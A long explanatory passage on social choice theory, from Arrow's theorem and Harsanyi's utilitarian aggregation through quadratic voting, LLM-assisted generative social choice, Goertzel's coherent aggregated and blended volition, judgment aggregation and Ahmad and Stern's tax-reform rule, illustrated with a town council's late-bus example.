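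The other three rules always produce a ranking, but they give up independence. Suppose the two commuters, back on the list, come to prefer all-night buses to a single late one and now rank the options C, B, A. Nobody has changed their mind about A against C, but plurality goes from putting A ahead by 4 to 3 to putting C ahead by 5 to 4, and Borda goes from a tie to a C lead of 10 to 8. Instant run-off fails in a similar way. If two of A's four supporters in the original example moved B above A, nobody's view of B against C would have changed, but A would drop out first and B would beat C by 6 to 3.

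This failure can be partly defended. If a voter ranks several options between C and A, that is some evidence that she strongly prefers C to A, and Borda uses it. But the evidence is weak, because it depends on which options are on the ballot.

Weakening the other conditions also causes problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that if strict collective preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, the only rules left are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict collective preference that goes against their own. Sen proved that even respect for unanimity can conflict with letting each person decide private matters for themselves.

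Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider dropping this restriction the most promising way to avoid his impossibility result.

### Adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi had already taken this route. In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, he argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His aggregation theorem starts from gambles, such as a policy with a 70% chance of reducing traffic and a 30% chance of doing nothing. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then society's utility for a gamble $p$ must have the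 form

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i U_i(p) + b$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $a_i$ is that person's weight and $b$ is a constant.

If two gambles give everyone the same utilities, society is indifferent between them, so society's utility $W$ can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two gambles puts each person's expected utility halfway between its values for the two, and the same must hold for society's. A function with this property for all such mixtures is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. If society must also prefer whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

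Harsanyi's other argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the assumptions under which this observer would rank policies by average utility:

$$W(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i(p)$$

Rawls rejected the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being each person, and the use of probability to represent ignorance. Others doubt that anyone can fully imagine having another person's preferences. If the observer also gives up her own preferences, she may no longer be a definite person who could make the judgement.

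Neither formula gives the council a way to compare two people. If the council multiplied every number in a night nurse's utility function by ten, the function would represent her choices among gambles equally well, but she would count ten times as much in the sum. Harsanyi thought the weights could be objective given enough facts about the individuals, and would otherwise rest on value judgements. One common fix sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. This gives a definite answer by assuming that the nurse, who would otherwise walk home at midnight, has no more at stake than a neighbour who slightly prefers a quiet street.

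Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles need not measure welfare. A cautious person and a bold one may enjoy the bus equally and still accept different odds of losing it. The choice between adding utilities and averaging them also matters when a policy changes how many people will exist, because the two methods can then rank policies differently. For a fixed number of people, they rank policies identically, as Mongin and Pivato note.

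Disagreement about the facts also causes a problem for the theorem. Suppose a reform will either raise one politician Ann's utility by 30 units and lower another politician Bob's by 70, or do the reverse, depending on how the world turns out. These payoffs come from an example in Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. If each politician is 80% sure of the outcome that suits them, each expects to gain $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 70 = 10$ units. Both therefore support the reform, although it will lower their combined utility by 40 whatever happens. Economists call this spurious unanimity.

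A society that always respects unanimity, including this kind, can't in general use a weighted sum that counts everyone. Kurata and Nakamura cite a result showing that the sum can give positive weight only to people who all share at least one probability estimate they find plausible. They then extend the principle to unanimous doubt, so that society may not call the reform at least as good as the status quo if no individual is confident that it is. Under this stronger principle, even people with the same range of plausible estimates can't all count. They recommend respecting such agreement only where people also want the same outcomes. A council would therefore do well to ask residents what they expect a policy to do, as well as whether they support it.

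### Letting people show how much they care

Asking people to score options from 0 to 10 records how strongly they feel, but a resident who wants to win has an incentive to give her favourite 10 and everything else 0. If people instead have a fixed number of points to divide among issues, exaggerating on one leaves fewer points for the others. But if each point counts as one vote, someone who cares only slightly more about one issue than the rest may still put all their points on it.

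Quadratic voting changes the price. Casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a voter could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. The economist Glen Weyl developed the method, and the case for it rests on a small calculation. Suppose a voter gains $u$ if her side wins and each extra vote has a small chance $q$ of deciding the result. If credits have a fixed value to her, she chooses $v$ to make

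$$quv - v^2$$

as large as possible, which gives $v = qu/2$. If $q$ is the same for everyone, people cast votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more total utility at stake wins. Six residents who cast one vote each against the late bus would lose to three who cast three votes each for it.

The result is still subject to the problem of comparing strength of feeling between people. If voters pay with money, rich people can buy more votes for the same strength of feeling. Equal budgets of artificial credits avoid this, but they show only how much someone cares about one issue relative to the others on the ballot. The nurse and her neighbour each have 100 credits, so their spending can't show which of them cares more overall. Voters can also gain by colluding, because ten votes cost one person 100 credits, while two people casting five each spend only 50 in total. One person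 with two accounts can save credits in the same way.

In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which of more than 100 bills to fund first. Each legislator had 100 credits, and an equal-pay bill came top with 60 votes. Taiwan has used quadratic voting to select projects in a public competition, giving each participant 99 credits so that nobody could cast ten votes for one project. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that it produced better choices than ordinary voting would have.

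In a 2017 survey study, David Quarfoot and colleagues found that answers on a conventional agreement scale bunched at the extremes, while quadratic votes spread out more. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez asked Californians about four proposed ballot measures and used the answers to estimate the effects of quadratic voting and storable votes, a simpler system in which people can save votes for the issues they care about most. In their estimates, both systems sometimes let minorities with strong preferences win, and both raised welfare compared with majority voting. Neither study tested a binding public vote, where organised groups would have much more reason to collude.

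### What rankings leave out

If the council has only rankings, it can still ask how bad its choice might be. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure called distortion, which is the total utility of the best option divided by that of the chosen one, in the worst case the rankings allow.

Suppose each of the nine voters has 1 unit of utility to divide among the three options in any way that fits their ranking, with ties allowed. A's four supporters could be indifferent and give each option a third, while C's three supporters give everything to C and the remaining two split theirs equally between B and C. Option A then totals 4/3 and C totals 16/3, which is four times as much. No other allowed division gives a larger ratio, so choosing A has a distortion of 4.

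By the same method, C has a distortion of 5 and B has a distortion of 7. The rankings are consistent with B being worthless to seven voters and the other two being indifferent. Judged by its worst case, B, the compromise, is the riskiest choice, and the safest is an option that a majority ranks last. But if everybody values their middle option half as much as their favourite, B has the highest total. The council should find out how much people like B before choosing between these answers, and it would learn more by asking a few questions about how strongly people feel than by counting the rankings in a cleverer way.

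Under the same assumption about utilities, the distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance can grow in proportion to the square of the number of options. Choosing by a suitable lottery reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of options.

Rules can guarantee better results if people and options are points in a space and each person's loss is the distance to the chosen option. No rule that doesn't use chance can then guarantee a distortion below 3, and in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one that guarantees 3. The lower limit comes from a case where half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, so the rankings give no reason to choose either. If the rule picks A, but A's supporters stand midway between the options and B's stand exactly at B, the average distance to A is 0.75, three times the average distance to B of 0.25.

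Surveys that ask people only to compare pairs lose even more information. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations ranking three options. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people have one ranking and half have its reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise results can't distinguish widely varied preferences from two opposed groups. Asking people to pick their favourite from sets of three would distinguish them. If the council knows that preferences are single-peaked, pairwise comparisons are enough.

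### Proposals too numerous to list

All these rules need a list of options, and whoever writes it has a lot of influence. If a city asks residents an open question, such as what it should do about transport, they could support any of countless proposals. Researchers have begun to use language models to write candidate proposals and predict how people would rate them, and rely on social choice theory for guarantees about the result.

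In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues produce a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. Their method looks for the statement and group of 20 that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

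The resulting list provably has a property called balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 or more people can all rate some statement, written or unwritten, at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. Suppose there were such a group. Until the method set aside the first of its members, the whole group was available, along with a statement they all rated at or above that level. The method would therefore have picked a statement that even the least satisfied person assigned to it rated at least that highly, so the first member set aside can't have rated their assigned statement below that level.

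The proof assumes that the model finds the best statement, predicts every rating correctly and can read everyone's opinions at once, which is impractical for a large population. Fish and colleagues show that if the model can read the opinions of only small groups, the guarantee can be impossible to achieve or require an exponential number of attempts. If the complexity of opinions is limited, however, random samples are enough, and their size needn't grow with the population.

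In August 2024 the team tested the method on abortion policy. GPT-4o wrote five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans, and a new sample of 100 rated them. The researchers then matched people to statements in equal groups, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when GPT-4o read all the opinions and wrote five statements without the method, so most of the success seems to come from the language model and from matching people to the statements that suit them. The method had a clearer advantage when the researchers compared each list with the other's statements. The largest group with a shared complaint had five people for the method's list and nine for the simpler one, both well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

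The sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), has the same main title and allows for model errors and statements of different lengths. If nine people in ten hold one view, two opposing statements of equal length would mislead a reader, so the new guarantee allocates words in proportion to support. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse. For example, if the model's statements win only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, a group must be 1.25 times as large to have a guaranteed claim.

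Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four, although two of its leads on one set of reviews could be due to chance. GPT-4o both generated the statements and scored them, so the test is weak evidence of whether the people concerned would feel represented.

A list of conflicting statements shows what people think, but a council often needs one statement that most people can accept. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the Habermas Machine for choosing its statements with a majority-based rule, which can override a large minority. They instead use Hervé Moulin's idea of a proportional veto. A group of 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to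 it. Among the nine voters, the five who rank A last can block A and the four who rank C last can block C, so only B remains.

The number of possible statements is endless, so "70% of the alternatives" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues measure the share by how often a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce those statements. They draw a random sample of statements, pick a person at random, delete that person's least favourite and repeat until one statement remains. They prove that this statement is very likely to withstand every veto, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that slightly raises the share of alternatives a group must prefer before it can veto. The number of statements needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the size of the population. No method can do much better in the worst case. Even so, a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires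 about 10,800 statements under their formula.

Much smaller samples worked well in their experiment, which used 100 simulated people, 100 statements and six political topics. Each rule used only 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated how much tolerance the winner needed to escape a veto when all 100 people were counted, where lower is better. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008, Borda 0.0075 and the Habermas Machine's rule 0.0108. Plurality averaged 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random, which scored 0.0609.

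Statements that a language model wrote from scratch also did well, until the researchers limited the population to conservatives. On abortion, a model that knew only the topic then scored 0.2775, worse than a random choice at 0.1751, while the veto-based rule stayed at 0.0013. Another language model simulated all the participants, and simulated respondents tend to exaggerate agreement within groups. The ranking of the voting rules is more believable than the exact scores, because the team found the same ranking in data from real preferences. The guarantee also depends on a fair source of statements. If the source rarely produces what a minority wants, that minority will struggle to find enough preferred alternatives to block anything.

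Sometimes nobody needs to pick a winner yet, only to rule out what society shouldn't accept. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call this collective consent and give three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority, or a decisively better option exists. Their main rule makes an option easier to block the fewer people approve of it. It guarantees that at least half the voters approve of every option that passes, and that a minority of $s$ people out of $n$ can block a share

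$$\frac{s}{n-s}$$

of the options. Out of 100 people, 10 could block 11% of the options and 40 could block 67%. A further filter ensures that if everyone approves of some options, only those pass.

Dong and colleagues ran several rules on five datasets, including election surveys, preferences about who should receive a kidney, and 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions. A simple majority threshold passed options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 cases and in 37 of the 60 kidney cases. A veto rule without a majority requirement passed options that most people rejected in 52 of the 319 cases, all 60 kidney cases and all nine election surveys. The combined rule avoided both failures, as had been proved, so the experiment mainly shows that the simpler rules often fail in practice.

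The analysis assumes that people answer truthfully. In a real vote, residents who only mildly dislike the late bus could help block it by calling it unacceptable, and the council could not tell them apart from residents who meant it.

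## Merging whole sets of goals and beliefs

Voting rules combine what people want without combining their reasons. One resident may back a late bus because she expects it to cut drink-driving, and another because he expects it to fill the town's pubs. A council that adopts their shared preference still doesn't know whether to keep the bus if drink-driving falls and the pubs stay empty. One response is to merge people's goals and beliefs into a single set.

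### Why goals need beliefs

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind coherent aggregated volition (CAV), gave a reason for this in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. People state their goals in terms whose meaning depends on what they believe. Most residents would agree that the town should be "safe at night", but someone who thinks traffic is the main danger would mean better crossings, and someone who fears assault would mean more police. A council that merged only the goals would record an agreement without knowing how to act on it.

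Leaving out beliefs can also hide spurious unanimity, like that of the two politicians who backed the same harmful reform. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which would kill him. Each is 85% sure he will win, so each expects to gain 0.10 by fighting.

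Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a unanimous preference should not bind a policymaker unless people also share their reasons for it. Applied strictly, this would disqualify many ordinary political agreements, including the two residents' support for the bus. The argument is most convincing when the reasons contradict each other, as the duellists' do, because then at least one person must be wrong.

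Because of cases like these, a planner who respects every unanimous preference can't in general give weight to everyone. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this problem can remain even when everyone shares a plausible probability estimate, if they find some estimates more plausible than others. If tastes are diverse enough, the planner must give somebody no weight unless everyone shares at least one estimate that they find most plausible.

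Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring society to follow unanimous indifference only between options for which everybody agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society's utility must then still be Harsanyi's weighted sum of individual utilities, and that its probabilities must also be a weighted sum of individual ones. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so it prefers that they stay at home.

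Averaging probabilities leaves out the evidence behind them. Suppose two engineers each give a new ticketing system a 90% chance of working on launch day, because each has found a different, unrelated fault with a 10% chance of stopping it. The average is 90%, but someone who knew about both would say 81%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this false agreement, which economists call complementary ignorance.

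### Coherent aggregated volition

CAV makes evidence part of the merger. Goertzel calls a person's goals and beliefs a "gobs", short for goal and belief set, and doesn't require it to be consistent. Given everyone's sets, a computer would search for a new one that does well on four criteria:

- Consistency: the set doesn't contradict itself.
- Compactness: it has a short description.
- Similarity: it is close, on average, to the sets people hold.
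- Evidence: its beliefs have good support.

One way to combine these is to give each candidate set $G$ a score,

$$w_1\,\text{consistency}(G) + w_2\,\text{compactness}(G) + w_3\,\text{similarity}(G) + w_4\,\text{evidence}(G)$$

and choose the set with the highest score. The criteria can conflict. If 80% of residents believe that the buses make a profit and the accounts show a loss, similarity favours the popular belief and evidence favours the true one, so the result depends on $w_3$ and $w_4$. Goertzel wanted a bias towards the facts, but not one that always overrode people's attitudes. He thought it hard to predict how someone who had built their goals around a false belief would react to losing it.

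He offered no values for the weights, and he left much else open:

- how to measure the distance between two sets
- how to average similarity across people
- how to measure compactness
- which logic to use when testing for consistency
- how to measure evidence
- whether to weight the criteria or look for a set that can't improve on one without doing worse on another
- which search algorithm to use

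Several of these seemingly technical choices affect who gets their way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example of three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Giving both differs from the friends' wishes on 0, 0 and 2 items, while giving only the book differs on one item for each friend. If the friends add up these distances and choose the option with the lowest total, giving both wins, with 2 against 3. If they square the distances first, which is one of the averaging methods Goertzel's scheme allows, giving only the book wins, with 3 against 4. Squaring gives more weight to the person who is furthest from the result.

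Compactness has a similar effect. "No buses on Sundays" is shorter than "no buses on Sundays, except to the hospital", so a strong preference for short descriptions works against anyone who needs an exception.

Goertzel considered the open parameters an advantage. He expected different groups to argue for different settings and get a family of results. He also suspected that Yudkowsky's CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone specified it as precisely. He may be right about CEV, but with its parameters open, CAV can't settle a dispute between groups who prefer different settings. They would need some other way to choose, such as a vote.

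### When majorities contradict each other

A simpler way to merge beliefs would be to take a majority vote on each one, but the result can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three councillors consider whether enough people would use a late bus ($p$), whether the council can afford it ($r$) and whether the council should run it ($q$). They all accept that it should run the bus exactly when the other two answers are yes:

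$$q \leftrightarrow (p \land r)$$

Amir answers yes to all three. Beth thinks people would use the bus but the council can't afford it, so she answers yes, no, no. Carl thinks the council can afford it but few people would use it, so he answers no, yes, no. By two to one, they agree that people would use the bus and that the council can afford it, but they also reject the bus by two to one.

This is the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts, where three judges can each apply the law correctly and still produce a majority verdict that contradicts their majority findings. The town gets its bus if the councillors vote on the reasons and deduce the answer, but not if they vote only on the bus.

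Methods other than majority voting also face this difficulty. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that when the questions are connected closely enough, as these are, only a dictatorship can meet all four of the following conditions. The method must accept any consistent answers, give a complete and consistent result, keep any answer on which everyone agrees, and decide each question using only people's answers to that question. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows as a special case.

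Computer scientists met a similar problem when combining databases or sensor readings that disagree. In their field, belief merging, a common method is to pick the consistent set of answers closest to the ones submitted. This gives up the condition that each question be decided separately. The usual measure, called the Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two sets differ. For the councillors, it gives:

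| Answers on $p$, $r$, $q$ | Distance from Amir | From Beth | From Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's answers (yes, yes, no) have a total distance of only 3, but they are inconsistent. Three consistent sets tie at 4, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. Minimising the largest distance from any one councillor doesn't break the tie, because that distance is 2 for all three.

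A different measure of distance breaks the tie. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Amir and Beth, for example, disagree about running the bus only because they disagree about the money. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of answers into another. Amir is then 1 away from Beth and 1 from Carl, while Beth and Carl are 2 apart. Amir's answers win with a total of 2, against 3 each for Beth's and Carl's, so the town runs the bus.

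CAV would also use evidence. If a trial service showed strong demand, the council could rule out Carl's answers, but Amir's and Beth's would remain tied until somebody checked the accounts. If the councillors were instead asking whether the bus is worth its cost, checking the accounts wouldn't be enough, because the answer would also depend on their goals.

Merging by distance can also reward lying. Carl believes the council can afford the bus, but if he mainly wants to stop it, he can claim otherwise and answer no to everything. Under the Hamming distance, Beth's answers then win outright with a total distance of 3, and the council rejects the bus.

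Belief merging fits CAV better than voting on a fixed list of questions does, because people can leave gaps or submit beliefs that break the rules the final set must obey. But most councils would use a questionnaire, and that choice can change the result. Merging people's full beliefs and then reading off the answers can contradict what some standard methods give when they combine people's answers directly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, compares the two approaches.

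The search also becomes harder as the sets grow. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and a population's goals and beliefs would need far more than thirty. One shortcut is to consider only the sets that people submitted and choose the one closest to everyone else's. This is much easier to compute, but the town would adopt all of one resident's opinions, including any that most people reject.

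### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel had a practical reason for searching over whole sets of beliefs instead of correcting beliefs one at a time. In experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program, he started with inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one with another that fitted the rest better. This sometimes produced beliefs very different from the original ones, even when there was a consistent set close to the originals.

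Suppose a resident believes the council should never run a service at a loss, but also wants it to keep the late bus, the library and the swimming pool, all of which lose money. Giving up her rule about losses would make her views consistent in one change. A program that removed one contradiction at a time, starting with the bus, would drop her goal of keeping the bus, then the library, then the pool. Her views would end up consistent, but she would have lost three things she wanted in order to keep a principle she may hardly have meant.

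Goertzel took his result as a warning about CEV's extrapolation of people's wishes. He admitted that his process differs from CEV's, and he published no figures, so his result is weak evidence against CEV. It is a better argument against trusting any correction just because its outcome is consistent.

### Coherent blended volition

By 2012 Goertzel thought that CAV was easy to mistake for an average of people's views. This is understandable, since average similarity is one of its criteria. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recast CAV as coherent blended volition (CBV), borrowing the idea of a conceptual blend from cognitive science. A blend combines the essential parts of several ideas into something new. If one resident wants a bus every 20 minutes until midnight and her neighbour wants a quiet street, an average might be a noisy bus every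 40 minutes, while a blend might be an electric minibus that people book by phone.

People would make this blend themselves and would have to agree that it contained enough of the essence of their own views. Goertzel and Pitt model the process on a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* and that opponents used in South Africa during the transition from apartheid. People with conflicting views work through possible futures together in detail. This builds trust, moves the argument from slogans to concrete situations and can produce ideas that no side would have had alone. CBV therefore relies on informed preferences, whereas CAV in its basic form starts from current ones.

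Surveys, reactions to hypothetical cases and online tools would supply the data. Goertzel and Pitt cite New Zealand's police, who in 2007 invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that social media would be adequate, because people online tend to talk to those who already agree with them, in messages too short to explain a difficult view.

They objected to leaving the work to a machine, partly because programmers could build CEV in many ways, and choosing between them would take subtle human judgement. They also saw no strong reason to expect that people's extrapolated wishes would agree, since equally intelligent people differ in their ethics. Even if the wishes did agree, the result might not reflect human needs in any way people could understand. Finally, they thought tools for deep discussion would be much easier to build than a machine that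 could extrapolate well.

Goertzel had raised a more personal objection in an earlier post. Yudkowsky had imagined a man, Fred, who decides to kill Steve but would be horrified by the decision if he outgrew his hatred. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie, and a machine concludes that a wiser Fred would not. Most people would stop the murder, but far fewer would let a machine stop the wedding. Goertzel thought that working out whether to marry Susie was part of being Fred. This is a good reason to let Fred choose his own wife, but a weaker reason to let him kill Steve, because Steve also has a stake in that decision.

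The best-known attempt to apply the idea comes from Taiwan. Audrey Tang, who later became the country's digital minister, helped run an online consultation about Uber using Polis. Thousands of people took part, including Uber drivers and taxi drivers, and in 2016 Tang called the result a "coherent blended volition". Nishio's *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* collects excerpts from Tang's account of how opinion developed. Four groups soon merged into two. One of these first called for the city to cancel Uber's company registration, but later settled on a milder demand that the ministry act against unlicensed vehicles. By the end, 95% of participants across the groups agreed that the government should make taxi firms improve until they matched Uber's quality. The government had promised to act on points of consensus or explain why it couldn't.

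This result is impressive for an online debate about taxis, but it falls well short of what Goertzel and Pitt described. Participants voted on separate statements instead of building a joint set of goals and beliefs, and better taxi service is a goal few people oppose. Tang still prefers blending to what Tang calls "maximal extrapolation", while accepting that blending is slower.

### Present faults and hidden choices

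Both proposals start from people as they are, so they inherit people's faults. Goertzel and Pitt imagine Bob, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be non-violent. CEV would discount Bob's wish because of his aspiration, and CAV would do so because the wish is presumably rare and fits badly with a compact account of human values. If most people shared Bob's hatred, CAV's criterion of similarity would favour it. Goertzel conceded that CAV would probably take on more of humanity's bad side than CEV. He suggested using the views people hold in a reflective mood, which would exclude passing rages but not calmly held prejudices.

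CBV gives people a chance to talk each other out of such views, and a Martian in the room could refuse to endorse the blend, but this protects only those who take part. CBV also leaves open whom to invite, who moderates and how much of a person's view is "enough". Letting one participant withhold agreement until the others give way gives the most stubborn person the most influence, while letting the organisers overrule her means they decide how much her agreement matters.

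Goertzel and Pitt also see a role for machines in CBV. They suggest that an advanced AI could moderate the discussions, summarise each round and pick participants who disagree. On uncontentious issues, it could act on profiles of people's beliefs, though anyone could still step in. These ideas would make it easier to include large numbers of people, since few have time for long conversations with strangers about everything that matters. They would also bring back some of the guessing about what people want that Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to avoid.

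Nobody has built either system for a whole population. Goertzel thought in 2010 that researchers could already test CAV on simple software agents with explicit goals and beliefs, and that a version for humanity might be feasible within a few decades, once machines could scan brains from outside. A town could try something much smaller now by asking residents for their reasons as well as their preferences, merging the answers under several distance measures, and publishing every result. Residents could then see whether the choice of measure affected the outcome and, if it did, which choice had decided it.

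## Choosing the next step: reform rules and where they fail

A government with a good estimate of its population's priorities still has to decide what to change. To find the best policy, it would have to predict how people would behave under policies nobody has tried. Economists have therefore developed rules for choosing a small improvement using mostly facts about the present. Taxes are the clearest example because their gains and losses are in money.

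### Moving revenue from one tax to another

Suppose a government taxes food and fuel. Poor households buy 50 units of food and 10 of fuel, and rich households buy 30 of food and 60 of fuel. The government can't afford to lose revenue, but it could collect more from one tax and less from the other. Ahmad and Stern set out a way to choose in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes* (1984).

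Their rule compares the harm done by raising one more pound from each tax. The government first estimates how much a small rise in each tax would cost each household. If the food tax goes up by 1p a unit, a household that buys 50 units loses about 50p. Buying less food in response hardly reduces this loss, because the units the household gives up were worth little more to it than they cost. The government then multiplies each household's loss by a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving that household an extra pound, and adds up the results.

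The government then estimates how much revenue each tax rise would bring in. The two groups buy 80 units of food, so a 1p rise in the food tax would bring in 80p if nobody changed their shopping. But people will buy a little less food, and perhaps less of other taxed goods, so suppose the rise brings in 75p. Suppose also that a 1p rise in the fuel tax, on sales of 70 units, brings in 64p.

Dividing the burden by the revenue gives the social cost of raising another pound from good $i$:

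$$\lambda_i = \frac{\sum_h \beta_h x_{hi}}{X_i + \sum_k t_k \dfrac{\partial X_k}{\partial t_i}}$$

Here $\beta_h$ is household $h$'s weight, $x_{hi}$ is the amount of good $i$ it buys, $X_i$ is total sales of that good and $t_k$ is the tax on good $k$. The sum in the denominator is the revenue the government gains or loses across all taxed goods because people change what they buy.

If food has the higher ratio, the government cuts the food tax by enough to lose £1 and raises the fuel tax by enough to gain £1. Its revenue stays the same, and weighted welfare rises by the difference between the two ratios.

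| Weights (poor, rich) | Food | Fuel | Tax to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | (2 × 50 + 30) / 75 = 1.73 | (2 × 10 + 60) / 64 = 1.25 | Food |
| 1 and 1 | (50 + 30) / 75 = 1.07 | (10 + 60) / 64 = 1.09 | Fuel |

The advice reverses because each £1 of revenue moved from food to fuel leaves the poor 51p better off and the rich 54p worse off. Anyone who gives the poor a weight above about 1.05 should cut the food tax. A government can therefore make the change without deciding whether the right weight is 1.5 or 3.

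To apply the rule, a government needs to know only what households buy, the current taxes, how total sales respond to prices, and the weights. It doesn't need a model of how each household would behave under very different taxes. But the rule gives only a direction. As the government shifts revenue from food to fuel, people's purchases and the ratios change, so the government has to keep recalculating. Ahmad and Stern deliberately left open how large a step to take and which to choose if several would help, because they thought considerations missing from any tax model might reasonably settle both.

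They applied the rule to India's taxes on goods in 1979–80. To set the weights, they used one number, $e$, for how much the government dislikes inequality:

$$\beta_h = \left(\frac{I_1}{I_h}\right)^e$$

where $I_h$ is spending per person in household $h$ and $I_1$ is the figure for the poorest. With $e=0$, every rupee counts equally. With $e=1$, a rupee is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and with $e=5$ it is worth a thirty-second as much. Hugh Dalton, an economist who later became Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought that $e$ was above 1 and possibly around 2.

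With $e=0$, the government should have raised the tax on cereals, which it was in effect subsidising by about 5% of their price, and cut the tax of about 24% on clothing. With $e=1$, the advice reversed. Cereals became the second most harmful source of extra revenue, after fuel and light, and clothing became one of the three least harmful. Ahmad and Stern's figures for nine household groups show why. Raising one rupee less from cereals and one rupee more from clothing would make the seven poorer groups better off by about 0.3 rupees in total and the two richest worse off by about 0.5.

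The estimate of revenue can matter as much as the weights. According to the theory of the second best, removing one distortion can do harm while others remain, so the calculation has to include how each tax affects the revenue from the others. *Policy as Projection* (Mejia, 2026) did this for American personal and corporate income taxes from 1947 to 2019, counting effects that built up over several years. Cutting personal taxes substantially increased the corporate profits available to tax, while cutting corporate taxes had a smaller effect in the other direction. By this measure, changing the mix of the two taxes without changing total revenue could have achieved almost all the potential gains until 1975, but less than 15% of them by the 2010s. The main estimates give everyone equal weight, though Mejia reports that other weights lead to similar conclusions.

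### Reading the weights off existing policy

The rule needs weights, and people disagree about them. One way to avoid choosing them is to assume that present policy is already the best available and work out which weights would make it so. Economists call this the inverse optimum. In the food and fuel example, the two ratios are equal when the poor have a weight of 1.05, so the existing taxes are optimal for a government with that weight.

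For India, this calculation gave absurd answers. When households were divided into nine groups, the poorest group had a weight of −126 and the next poorest 171. A negative weight means that the government would consider it an improvement if that group lost money. Ahmad and Stern concluded that the taxes weren't optimal by anybody's standards.

Negative weights are a useful warning. By a result in linear algebra, either some set of non-negative weights makes the present taxes optimal, or a small reform could raise more revenue without making any group worse off, but not both. Ahmad and Stern found such a reform, which raised taxes on cereals, milk and meat, among other goods, and cut them on sugar, clothing and fuel. If the revenue from each good could change by at most one rupee, the government would gain 0.32 rupees. When they divided households into 28 groups instead of nine, the gain fell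 to 0.21, because a reform is more likely to hurt at least one group when there are more groups. Even with 28 groups, some families could lose when their group on average does not.

A reform that harms no group is the easiest step to defend, but choosing among several such reforms can again require deciding how much weight to give each group. The one that raised the most revenue increased the tax on cereals. Another, designed to help the poorest group as much as possible without hurting the rest or losing revenue, cut that tax.

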